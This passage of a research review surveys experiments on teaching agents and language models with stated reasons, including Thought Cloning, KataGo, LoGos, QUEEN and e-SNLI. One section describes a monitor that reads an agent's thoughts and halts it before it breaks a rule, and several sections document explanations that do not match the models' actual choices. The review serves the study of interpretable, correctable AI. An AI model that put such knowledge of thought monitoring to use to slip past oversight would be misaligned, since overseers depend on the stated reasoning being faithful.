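They checked the difference a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training and at the end, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how the runs rank. Against the move-only agent, the p-values were 0.012, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.008. Against the agent with both parts but no thoughts, they were 0.008, 0.012, 0.008 and 0.008. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so if the test was two-sided, the smallest possible p-value was 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008, which occurs only when every run of one agent beats every run of the other.

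The comparison with the move-only agent is not quite fair. According to the *Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023), that agent started with the standard BabyAI learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each update, while Thought Cloning's peak rate was ten times higher. This could account for some of the difference in speed. The agent with both parts but no thoughts used the same settings as Thought Cloning and still performed worse at all four checkpoints, which is better evidence that the thoughts themselves helped.

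Thought Cloning's advantage grew on missions unlike those in training. Hu and Clune measured a mission's difficulty by the number of steps the solver needed and by a complexity score, which counted the tasks and any rules about their order. Training missions averaged 84 steps and a complexity score of 2.7. The hardest test missions needed more than 425 steps or had a complexity score of 9. Missions that long had less than a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing in training, and missions that complex less than a 1 in 6,000 chance. Thought Cloning was significantly better at every difficulty outside the training range. It stayed ahead when both agents got extra training on the harder missions, except at a complexity score of 4, where both were nearly perfect.

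A likely reason is that even a very long mission consists of short, familiar plans, such as opening a door or fetching a key. An agent that has learned to carry out each plan only has to put them in a new order. In another test, Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, and the agent did almost perfectly even on the hardest missions. The lower part had therefore learned to carry out plans well, and most of the remaining failures came from bad plans.

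### Reading the thoughts and acting on them

Christiano also predicted that justifications would make a system easier to inspect and correct. To test inspection, Hu and Clune counted how often the agent stated its actions, other than moving around, in its thoughts before taking them. It almost always did, even on missions far outside the training range.

A monitor then read each of the agent's thoughts and halted the agent before it acted if it planned to break a rule. Separate tests banned touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission asked for. The agent had never trained on any of these rules, but the monitor prevented nearly all violations. Developers can therefore add a new rule without retraining the agent, though a halted agent can't finish its mission.

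Correcting the agent also worked. When Hu and Clune supplied the solver's thoughts, the agent completed a median of 96.0% of tasks on the missions furthest from training (95% confidence interval: 87.6% to 100%) and 99.2% on ordinary missions.

These results give stronger evidence than the accurate announcements do that the thoughts affect the actions, because supplying better thoughts would only have helped if the lower part used them. But the supplied thoughts always suited the situation, so this wasn't a full test of editing. It didn't test what the agent would do if a trainer replaced one sensible plan with another, or told it to open a door it could see was already open.

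### The agent that wouldn't give up on a blue box

Reading the thoughts also helped Hu and Clune fix a fault in their training method. An early version of the agent did well in training but often failed in tests. In one mission, it had to put a blue box and a green box next to a purple door. At step 53 it formed the thought "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission", and it kept that thought until it ran out of time at step 2,880.

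The cause was teacher forcing. In training, the agent had worked only from the solver's thoughts, which were nearly always right, so it had never practised abandoning a bad plan. Switching abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own didn't work either, because the agent then produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". Hu and Clune instead reduced the share of the solver's thoughts gradually, from 100% near the start of training to zero at the end. On the same mission, the new agent had the same wrong thought at step 53, but abandoned it at step 131, opened a grey door and finished the mission at step 624. Starting with correct thoughts also guards against the opposite problem, the early mistakes that spread in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiments.

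This is the kind of debugging Christiano had in mind. A log of actions would have shown the agent wandering for 2,800 steps, but not that it had a single plan the whole time. This is only one case, though, and the people reading the agent's thoughts had built it and knew exactly how they had trained it.

### Thoughts that were true by construction

The data for *Thought Cloning* contained no human thoughts, although the paper's full title refers to "imitating human thinking". Each phrase described the plan the solver was following, so it was necessarily faithful, like the speech of Orseau's counting teacher. The solver also supplied a thought at every step, omitted nothing, and always used the same wording for the same plan.

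The added noise doesn't make the data much more like human data. A random thought followed by random actions is easy to recognise as noise because it has nothing to do with the mission. Mistakes in people's reports are harder to spot, as they were in the shoppers' explanations of their stocking choices. Thought Cloning therefore shows what imitation with justifications can achieve when the justifications are nearly ideal. Hu and Clune expected the method to work best on huge collections of online videos in which people talk while they play, but they didn't test this.

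### Copying a search instead of a sentence

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues also used programs as demonstrators in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), but they used no language. Their agents copied the intermediate results of the expert's calculation.

In a maze, for example, the expert used breadth-first search, which spreads out one square at a time until it connects the agent to the goal, then traces the route back. Yang and colleagues saved a map of the search after each stage. They trained a network to predict each map from the previous one, and the agent read its next move from the last map. Because the move depended only on that map, the agent couldn't choose a move without using the procedure.

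The agents trained on between 5 and 40 mazes and were tested on ten new ones. In the larger mazes, 32 squares across, agents that copied the search solved all the new layouts, while agents that copied only the moves solved none, despite doing nearly perfectly on their training mazes.

A third type of agent learned to predict the search maps as a side task, with the move as a separate output. It received the same information as the agents that copied the search. The side task helped in mazes 16 squares across but not in the larger ones. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through similar mazes, the side-task agent did about as well as the search-copying agent on the training mazes but worse on new ones. In these tasks, agents got the full benefit of learning the search procedure only when they carried it out before acting.

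The benefit was smaller in a task where two simulated robot arms swept particles into a pair of bowls. The expert program knew the exact position of every object, while the agent saw only images. Yang and colleagues had the agent first predict the point the expert was aiming for and then choose its movement. With 1,000 demonstrations, the agent got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

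They also tested the method on five simplified Atari games, using a tree search similar to AlphaZero's as the expert. Recording the whole search would have been unwieldy, so they kept only the best line of play it found. The agent learned to predict the position that line led to and then work backwards to its next move. It did better than the other imitation-trained agents in games with added randomness or rising difficulty. With added randomness, it also did better than the tree search it had learned from, which performed poorly there without extensive tuning.

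Recording one line from a large search is similar to a Go commentator saying "D14 breaks the ladder." Yang and colleagues list as a limitation of the method that someone has to decide which parts of the calculation to record for each new task, possibly by trial and error. Predicting the steps also takes extra computation. They suggest asking human demonstrators to explain their thinking, but all the experts in their experiments were programs.

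### When the right action doesn't reveal the right rule

Sometimes two rules agree on every example, so no number of examples can show which one the demonstrator is using. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this situation in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agents entered a simulated room of objects and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, in shape and in texture, so an agent that looked for the unusual colour earned the same rewards as one that looked for the unusual shape.

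In the test, one object had an unusual colour, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. During training, other agents also had to predict a written explanation that always mentioned the same feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the others.

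This is evidence that explanations could also teach the AI imitating the office manager how far ahead to plan, which wasn't clear from past orders. But the explanations here repeatedly named the relevant feature, whereas a manager might mention a time limit only occasionally.

Explanations also helped with ordinary odd-one-out tasks, in which only one feature made the correct object unusual. Agents that predicted explanations solved these tasks more than 90% of the time. Without explanations, agents learned part of the task in a two-dimensional world and did little better than chance in a three-dimensional one. In a harder version, agents could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature earned the reward. Only agents that predicted explanations learned to run these experiments.

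Explanations taken at random from other rooms didn't help the agents, and explanations about the right room that ignored what the agent was doing helped much less than ones that took it into account. Giving agents the explanations to read instead of having them predict them didn't help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

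These agents produced their explanations and actions as separate outputs, and the tests didn't use the explanations. The results confirm that reasons can speed up learning even when the finished system doesn't use them to choose its actions. The side task helped little in the maze experiments, but the tasks differ. Once an agent has learned that shape is what matters, it can apply this immediately, whereas every new maze needs a new search.

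A program wrote all the explanations, and the agents learned from rewards, not by imitation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the work with agents that only imitated an expert. Again, explanations helped the agents learn and determined which feature they used when the training examples fit more than one.

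In the 2023 paper, agents also learned one task well by imitation without explanations. An expert changed each of five linked quantities in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. The agents learned to do the same and came close to the best possible score, even when the solution relied on a link that had never existed in training. Explanations mattered more when agents had to work from images and compare objects.

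### Recording people as they play

*Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent that plays computer games with a keyboard and mouse. ByteDance had people play about 500 games while thinking aloud, and asked them to explain at least three key moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, a language model tidied it up, and each thought was matched to the action it fitted best. These recordings supplied 127 billion of the more than 500 billion tokens in the training set. The paper says that working out players' thoughts afterwards is nearly impossible, which agrees with Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud.

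Many of the recorded thoughts were too abstract to indicate what the player would do next, and some players stopped playing while they talked, so their thoughts were not paired with any action. Both problems made it harder for the agent to learn how thoughts and actions were connected.

In a later stage of training, ByteDance therefore replaced many of the thoughts. It first looked for moments when the agent, without writing a thought, failed to predict the player's action. The agent then wrote a new thought for each moment and predicted again. ByteDance kept the thought only if the new prediction matched what the player did.

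This filter favours thoughts that affect the action, but it doesn't check whether they are the player's reasons. Suppose a player turns left to collect a coin, and the agent writes that the exit is on the left. The thought leads to the right action, so it stays in the data. DeepSeek similarly selected R1's reasoning by whether it led to a correct answer.

ByteDance also compared how well the agent played when it never thought, when it thought at every step, and when it thought only at selected moments:

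| When the agent thinks | Minecraft tasks completed (%) | Score in Doom, a shooting game | Time in a racing game (seconds, lower is better) | Score in 2048, a number puzzle | Average tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 986 | 68 |
| At selected moments | 63 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 924 | 37 |

Thinking doubled the score in the puzzle, which rewards planning, but lowered it in the shooting game, where delays are harmful. Constant thinking also led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had reached a goal and stop acting. In those cases, its thoughts clearly affected its actions for the worse.

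None of these comparisons measures what the spoken thoughts contributed. Measuring this would require a second agent trained on the same play with the speech removed, like Hu and Clune's move-only agent. The largest improvement in Minecraft, from 42% to 65%, came from adding 200 billion tokens from other games, which changed much more about the training data than the amount of speech.

Other teams collected commentary after the game. For *SIMA 2* (2025), players watched recordings of their own play and described what they had been doing. *Lumine* (2025), which presents an agent for the adventure game *Genshin Impact*, used annotators who watched other people's play and wrote about 15,000 first-person thoughts to explain it. These covered 15 hours of play, less than 1% of the 2,424 hours the team had recorded. This takes much less work than having everyone talk while playing, but the thoughts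 are one person's guesses about another person's reasons. If the guesses are plausible, an agent can learn to plan from them, though it can't learn what the player actually had in mind.

*Dyna-Think* (2025) reports that agents performed worse when they trained on long reasoning that included material unrelated to the final action. The remedy was to have a language model cut the unrelated parts. The reasoning came from another AI system, not from people, but the result fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that irrelevant explanations don't help.

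Recording people's thoughts is also becoming easier. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles, and automated the transcription and analysis that had limited the size of such studies. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people playing games whose rules and goals they had to discover. The recordings cover 144 completed games and 136,876 actions.

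A player who keeps pushing an object in such games might be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake, and speech can show which. But the players didn't voice every change in their thinking, even though a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. After a rule first came into play, they took an average of 91 more actions before their words or behaviour showed that they understood it. In half of the games, they also described at least one rule only roughly, for example by saying that an enemy follows the player but not how far behind. Thought Cloning's solver never left such gaps. Liu and colleagues used their recordings to study how people learn, and did not train an agent on them.

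## Experiments in Go and chess

One of Christiano's examples of a justification in Go was a remark that a group is dead. The Go program KataGo learns to predict something close to this, although no person tells it which groups are dead. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) measured how much this speeds up KataGo's learning.

### Predicting who will own each point

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and learns from games against itself. Its network predicts the next move and the winner, and also the final score and which player will own each point when the game ends. If the network predicts that Black will own the points under a group of White stones in a corner, it is in effect predicting that the group is dead.

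When every point has a single owner, the ownership prediction adds this term to the training loss on a full-size board:

ownership loss = −(1.5 / 361) · Σ ln p(actual owner of the point)

The sum runs over all 361 points. Suppose the network is 99% confident about the owner of every point but wrong about the 15 points in one corner. Each of those points adds 4.61 to the sum, and each of the others adds 0.01, so the corner accounts for about 95% of the loss. Training therefore mostly corrects the network's predictions for the corner. Wu points out that if the network were trained only on who won, it would have to guess which part of the board it had predicted wrongly.

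To measure the benefit, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest of the six slowdowns Wu measured. After equal training, the full version had an Elo rating of 1329 and the reduced version 1139, which means the full version should win about three in four games between them. The predictions were still helping at the end of these runs, when KataGo played at roughly the level of a human professional and must already have been good at judging territory. Wu removed both predictions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ownership alone.

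KataGo has separate code for working out ladders. In another of Wu's runs, training took 1.55 times as long without the ladder information, a few other hand-made inputs and two shortcuts for finishing games. This gives only a rough idea of how much the ladder code helps, because Wu removed all of these together.

KataGo's ownership labels describe how the whole board turned out. Unlike a commentator's reason, such as "D14 breaks the ladder", they don't indicate which points mattered for a particular move. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo makes ownership predictions only to speed up training and doesn't use them when it plays. A trainer could look at them to see whether the network predicts that a corner group is dead, but overwriting them wouldn't change the next move.

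### A language model that explains its Go moves

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to discuss a Go position and then choose a move. They started from the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5, neither of which could play Go at a useful level.

For the first stage of training, they took 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, and had KataGo analyse each one. They then put the analysis into a template with four steps:

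1. Name the player whose turn it is.
2. Try several moves, giving a likely continuation and a win rate for each.
3. Choose the best move.
4. Repeat the player, the move and the win rate in a fixed format.

In one example, White considers C10, D10 and C9, with win rates of 52.4%, 51.8% and 51.5%, and chooses C10.

The training data also included 100,000 comments by professionals and strong amateurs on positions, taken from public sources. As a separate task, the model was trained to write the comment for a given position. The researchers added worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, mostly written by other AI models, so that LoGos would also learn to reason at length.

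The second stage was reinforcement learning. For each position, LoGos wrote sixteen answers, and the training compared their rewards as DeepSeek's did. An answer could earn up to 1 for KataGo's first choice of move, up to 0.8 for its second or third, and up to 0.6 for its fourth to tenth. Any other move in the right format earned 0.1. LoGos lost part of the reward if it misjudged the win rate, but the reward did not depend on whether its explanation was true.

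The larger version reached 88.6% on a test of 1,000 positions, and the smaller one 88.1%. The test is lenient, because a move counts as correct if it is among the candidates KataGo listed, and KataGo can list ten. Scores still correlate strongly (0.92) with results in actual games across the models Ma and colleagues compared. The best general-purpose model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%.

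### What the template contributed

To test whether the template mattered, Ma and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model on only the best move in the first stage. After reinforcement learning, its score stayed below 50%, compared with 88% for the model trained on the template. They also tried reinforcement learning on existing models without the first stage. None of these reached 67.4%, the score of a KataGo network that imitates beginners.

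This is a large effect, but the template supplied much more than a reason for one move. Each example contained several moves with continuations and win rates from a very strong program, whereas a bare-move example contained a single move. Both models then had to reason at length about Go during reinforcement learning. The model trained on the template had already been trained to write out Go analysis, while the bare-move model had been trained in long reasoning only on other subjects. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of this earlier practice.

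Specialised networks can also learn to play well without explanations. KataGo's network for imitating the strongest human players learned from game records and scored 87.8% on the same test. LoGos's lead of less than one percentage point means little on a test of 1,000 positions. The written analysis may therefore have made up for the difficulty of teaching Go to a language model, rather than adding something that every imitator trained without it would lack.

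Some of that difficulty came from the input. LoGos received each position as a list of moves, such as "1.X-Q16 2.O-D16", and had to work out where the stones stood, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. In one game against another program, it was well ahead for 160 moves, then made several mistakes in the next 40 and lost. Its written reasoning at one point was that it needed to answer Black's last move at H8, but the best move was at H16. When Ma and colleagues also gave the model a 19-by-19 grid of the stones, its accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves. An imitator may therefore fail to learn a reason like "the corner group is dead" just because the corner is hard to reconstruct from its input.

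### Good moves, unreliable explanations

Amateur Go players then reviewed 226 of LoGos's answers, judging the move and the explanation separately:

| Explanation | Correct moves | Incorrect moves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

LoGos chose a correct move in 218 cases (96.5%). It explained only 121 of those moves correctly (56%) and 37 wrongly. The reviewers called the other 60 explanations ambiguous.

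In this sample, looking for bad explanations would have been a poor way for a trainer to find bad moves. Of the 40 explanations that the reviewers marked as incorrect, 37 accompanied good moves. Five of the eight bad moves came with explanations that the reviewers considered correct or ambiguous. Eight bad moves are too few for a firm estimate.

Some of the errors were misused terms. LoGos called D17 a "star point", one of the marked points on the board, but the star point is next to it, at D16. It also called a one-space jump a knight's move. A trainer could ignore such mistakes if the rest of the explanation made sense. The ambiguous answers may be a bigger problem. In one position, a move at O4 cut Black's stones apart, but LoGos wrote that it neutralised Black's attack and gave White a solid base. That description is roughly true, but it would fit many other moves equally well.

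An answer that Ma and colleagues present as a success has a similar weakness. When choosing White's first move, LoGos considered D4, D3 and D16 and gave each a win rate of 52.3%. It preferred D4, partly because of the proverb "corners first, then sides". All three moves are in corners, so the proverb can't explain why it chose D4 over the others, just as quality couldn't explain the shoppers' choice among identical stockings.

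LoGos imitated the style of a human commentator very well. Its text described sighing, laughing and rolling an imaginary stone between its fingers before it announced a move. An evaluator judging how human the explanations sounded might score them highly, and would need to know Go to notice that many were wrong. Ma and colleagues considered rewarding correct use of Go terms, but concluded that no language model could interpret the terms well enough to judge their use.

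### When bare moves were enough

In chess, training on bare moves worked much better than it had for LoGos. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) also started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They trained it on several kinds of data, using the same number of tokens in each comparison, and then applied reinforcement learning.

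Data that gave only the best move led to the strongest play. Data that gave the best line (the next four to six moves by both sides) and how much it would gain worked about as well. Two kinds of data containing more prose did worse. In one, a program accurately described the branches that a chess engine explored and rejected in its search. In the other, language models explained how an engine's line would unfold. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the prose diluted the chess content, because the descriptions of searches contained few moves and evaluations among many stock phrases that the model could memorise.

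The method of comparison may account for some of the disagreement with LoGos. When each kind of data gets the same number of tokens, the data with short answers covers more positions. This comparison is fair if training time is the main constraint. If the main constraint is finding positions or getting experts to play, giving each method the same number of positions would be fairer. The chess model also saw a diagram of the board, while LoGos had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

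Bare moves and best lines were the two best kinds of training data, but they affected the model's reasoning differently. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on bare moves often wrote reasoning that didn't fit the move it chose, while the model trained on best lines wrote reasoning that did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the move, but a trainer has little use for reasoning that contradicts it. Training on best lines, which show the model where a move leads, was also more stable and involved little loss of playing strength.

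### Explanations written around an engine's answer

In several other chess projects, software supplied the reasons. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), language models had to choose the better of two moves. A model trained without explanations was right 63.5% of the time. Similar models reached 89.7% with a description of each move's strategic purpose, 94.6% with a short continuation and a description of the result, and 95.2% with both kinds of explanation.

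The models were given these explanations alongside the moves, even in the test, and didn't write them, so the figures measure how much the explanations revealed about the right choice. Chess experts, including players of world-champion level, had devised rules for deciding which strategy suited a position, and each strategy had about twenty stock phrasings. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the continuations. The strategic descriptions therefore drew on human knowledge of chess, but they weren't players' own accounts of why they had made a move.

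In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write the reasoning behind solutions to chess puzzles. They gave it each puzzle with Stockfish's solution and told it to reason as if it didn't know the answer. They then trained C1, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 39,000 of these explanations. C1 solved 40.9% of test puzzles, and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8% without the solutions.

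In a smaller trial with 8,000 examples, accuracy was 20.1% when the explanations were written as if searching for the answer and 16.3% when they weren't, perhaps because an explanation written as a search has to show how someone might find the answer, not just justify it. The reasons are still invented after the choice, and the method seems to work less well on difficult puzzles. Reinforcement learning lowered C1's accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning for these puzzles didn't capture why the solutions worked. Their published comparisons don't include a version of C1 trained on the moves alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

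### Seven rounds of better explanations

The strongest of these explaining programs is QUEEN, presented in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). QUEEN joins a small language model to a network from the chess program Leela. The network plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead, but it produces no words. Connecting layers let the language model draw on the network's internal activity as it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on questions with definite answers, such as which pieces stand on a given line or which moves would give check.

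They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol. Each explanation discusses the position before giving the best move, a likely continuation, a few promising alternatives and an evaluation. The resulting model had a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of improvement followed. In each one, the model picked three promising moves in a position, and then explained the three positions that these moves would lead to. A second language model combined the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position. This resembles the standard way of calculating the value of a position, V, by looking one move ahead:

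V(x) = max over m of −V(position after m)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Suppose the three moves lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent. The first move is best, and makes the original position worth +2.25 to the player. The new explanation presents that move as best and describes what is wrong with the others. If Stockfish judged the new line better than the model's original one, the explanation went into the next round's training data.

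The ratings over the seven rounds were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each is based on only 32 games, so the margin of error is roughly 100 points either way. The drop in the fifth round may be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be. The final rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters on the chess site Lichess. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071, and C1 lost all 32 of its games.

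QUEEN's use of chess concepts was much weaker than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol rated explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used concepts such as forks and outposts correctly. QUEEN scored 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol may have favoured its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN has a problem with concepts. Their method checks moves against Stockfish in every round but doesn't check concepts, so if the model wrongly calls a move a fork, the mistake can pass into the combined explanation and then into the next round of training.

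The procedure also chose the move before generating the explanation. The second language model had instructions to pick the move with the best number, even if the prose favoured another, and to write an explanation that supported it. QUEEN itself writes its analysis before its move, so the move could depend on the analysis, but in its training data the move was chosen first.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's choice and then writing a justification for it. They selected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN disagreed with Leela in 53.8% of them. That makes simple copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the written analysis decided the move, because the connecting layers could have biased QUEEN toward a move before it wrote anything. Editing the analysis would be a more direct test.

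QUEEN also remains weaker than the Leela network inside it. Putting the network's knowledge into words evidently loses some of it, or at least makes it harder to use.

In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with text from templates. A program explored the position and described changes in features such as mobility and king safety, in phrases like "centralizes the black knight". It also used a network trained to imitate weak human players to include mistakes they might make, and explained why those mistakes failed. This version started at 2115 and reached 2432, 2476 and 2497 over the next three rounds, ahead of the main version at every stage so far. Strong play therefore didn't require fluent explanations from a leading language model. The templates may have helped because their analysis was more accurate or covered more mistakes, but the experiment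 doesn't test these separately.

### What gets lost in words

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured how much is lost when an engine's knowledge is put into words. They trained two versions of a language model with access to Leela. Both could get a text summary of Leela's top moves and evaluations, and one, LLAMIA, also received Leela's internal activity, converted into a form it could take as input.

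LLAMIA did better than the text-only version on all six chess tasks. Its game commentary scored 0.75, compared with 0.40. Its explanations of individual moves overlapped more in wording with human players' comments, scoring 45.8 against 33.2. It also predicted human play better, matching 53% of moves on a standard test, compared with 45%. Harini and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt". It didn't close when they used larger language models, and it grew during training.

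Twelve skilled chess players compared commentary from the two versions and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. They saw a bigger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. The text summary was usually enough to describe what was happening on the board, but it was less useful for explaining why a move was strong.

This text was a fixed summary of moves and numbers, so a thoughtful commentator's remarks might lose less information. The result still suggests that reasons work best when added to other data. A Go player who chooses a move because the shape looks right may know more than any remark about the move conveys, and an imitator needs the moves to learn the rest.

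### Human reasons or engine analysis?

Most of these systems learned from analysis by software, and only two used explanations that people had written about particular positions or moves:

| System | Source of the reasons | Comparison without them |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | How its own games ended | Yes |
| LoGos | KataGo's analysis and 100,000 human comments | Yes for the analysis, no for the comments |
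| Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess models | Engine lines and text from programs and language models | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' chess models | Rules devised by experts, and engine lines | Yes, but the test also supplied the reasons |
| C1 | A language model explaining an engine's solution | No |
| QUEEN | A language model or templates, then its own explanations | No |
| LLAMIA | Human commentary and an engine's internal activity | No for the commentary |

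KataGo and LoGos are good evidence that intermediate facts and worked analysis can help a system learn a board game, but they don't show that a player's own reasons would also help. Ma and colleagues credit the human comments with teaching LoGos its Go vocabulary, but they never trained a version without them. Even that comparison would not fully test Christiano's proposal, because LoGos learned to comment on positions and to choose moves as separate tasks.

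A direct test would train models to imitate the same human moves with and without the players' reasons, and compare how many examples each model needed. A small first test could use 100,000 moves. If players took thirty seconds to explain each move, this would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person.

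## Experiments with language models, robots and cars

Researchers have used a language task to compare how a system learns the same answers with and without people's reasons, a test that the Go and chess experiments lacked. For *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), more than 6,000 crowd workers explained the answers for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by pointing out that holding a stick means using your hands.

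### What people's explanations added

A network trained only on the labels classified 84.01% of new pairs correctly, averaged over five runs. A network that also learned to write an explanation after each label classified 83.96% correctly. Camburu and colleagues welcomed this result because the second network could produce explanations and still classify about as accurately. The result doesn't support the idea that reasons speed up learning, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a speed-up because both networks trained on the whole collection, and reasons should help most when examples are scarce.

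The explanations made slightly more difference on other tasks. When Camburu and colleagues reused the networks' internal representations of sentences for ten other language tasks, the network trained on explanations did significantly better on four and significantly worse on one. On two other collections of sentence pairs, its accuracy was only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points higher, less than the variation between runs.

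They also tried the reason-first order, in which one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 81.7%, but the explanations improved. In a check of 100 test pairs, 64% of the explanations were correct, compared with 35% for the label-first network on the pairs it had labelled correctly. Part of this improvement came from a better design for the explaining network; without it, the figure was 50%. Camburu and colleagues had also tuned the label-first network for the accuracy of its labels, not its explanations.

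One of their results supports Christiano's view that reasons help an evaluator. Some words predict the label, such as "nobody", which appears mostly in contradictions, so a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair guessed 66 of 100 labels correctly. A similar network wrote correct explanations for only about 7 of the same 100 pairs. An evaluator who saw only the labels might think the first network understood the task, but explanations would quickly show that it didn't.

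### Learning from a larger model's reasons

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, measured how many examples reasons could save. They had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, write reasons for the answers to questions from four collections, including the sentence pairs above. They then trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, to give either the answer or the reason, depending on a marker at the start of the question:

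loss = answer loss + λ · reason loss

Here λ sets the weight given to the reasons. In use, T5 gives only the answer. Christiano's procedure is similar, except that it produces a justification and then discards it.

The second column below shows how much of the data T5 needed when trained on both answers and reasons to beat a version trained on all the data with answers only. The other columns give accuracy with all the data.

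| Task | Data needed with reasons (%) | Answers only (%) | Answers and reasons as separate tasks (%) | Reason then answer in one text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 12.5 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Harder sentence pairs | 25 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| Common-sense questions | 75 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 80 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 63.0 |

The eightfold reduction in training examples on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because reasons raised accuracy by only 1.1 points when the model was trained on all the data. When extra examples barely improve a model, it takes many of them to match even a small gain. Reasons also raised accuracy on common-sense questions by 1.1 points, but reduced the number of examples needed by only a quarter.

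Writing the reason before the answer removed most of the benefit, and on two tasks the results were slightly worse than with training on answers alone. Jang and Lukasiewicz had also found that models were less accurate when the reason came first. These results suggest that, for tasks a model can do in one step, reasons help more as an extra training exercise than as something to write before each answer.

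Some of the improvement may have come from general knowledge that T5, a much smaller model, picked up from PaLM's reasons. To reduce this advantage, Hsieh and colleagues ran a second comparison in which PaLM also supplied the answers, so both versions of T5 learned from it. Reasons still helped on all four tasks. When the reasons came from a 20-billion-parameter model instead, T5 scored 48.2% on the harder sentence pairs, keeping most of the gain it had made with PaLM's reasons.

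This doesn't show that training on a model's reasons works better than training on a person's, because T5, unlike the network in the 2018 experiment, had already been trained on a large amount of text. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the two more directly in *Shape of Thought*, training small models on competition mathematics solutions written either by people or by a larger model. Gemma-2-2B reached 17% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19% with the people's solutions, while both reached 23% with the model's. Having a language model paraphrase the people's solutions also improved results, so the wording accounts for at least part of the difference.

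### A few thousand long solutions

Since 2025, developers have trained many smaller models on long reasoning produced by stronger ones, as DeepSeek did with reasoning from R1. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 17,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. According to Chandra and colleagues, two other 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, found that as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples could be enough.

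So few examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics. Most of it was presumably in the model already, and the training taught the model to use it more persistently. Li and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which suggested to them that the model was learning a way of working rather than new facts.

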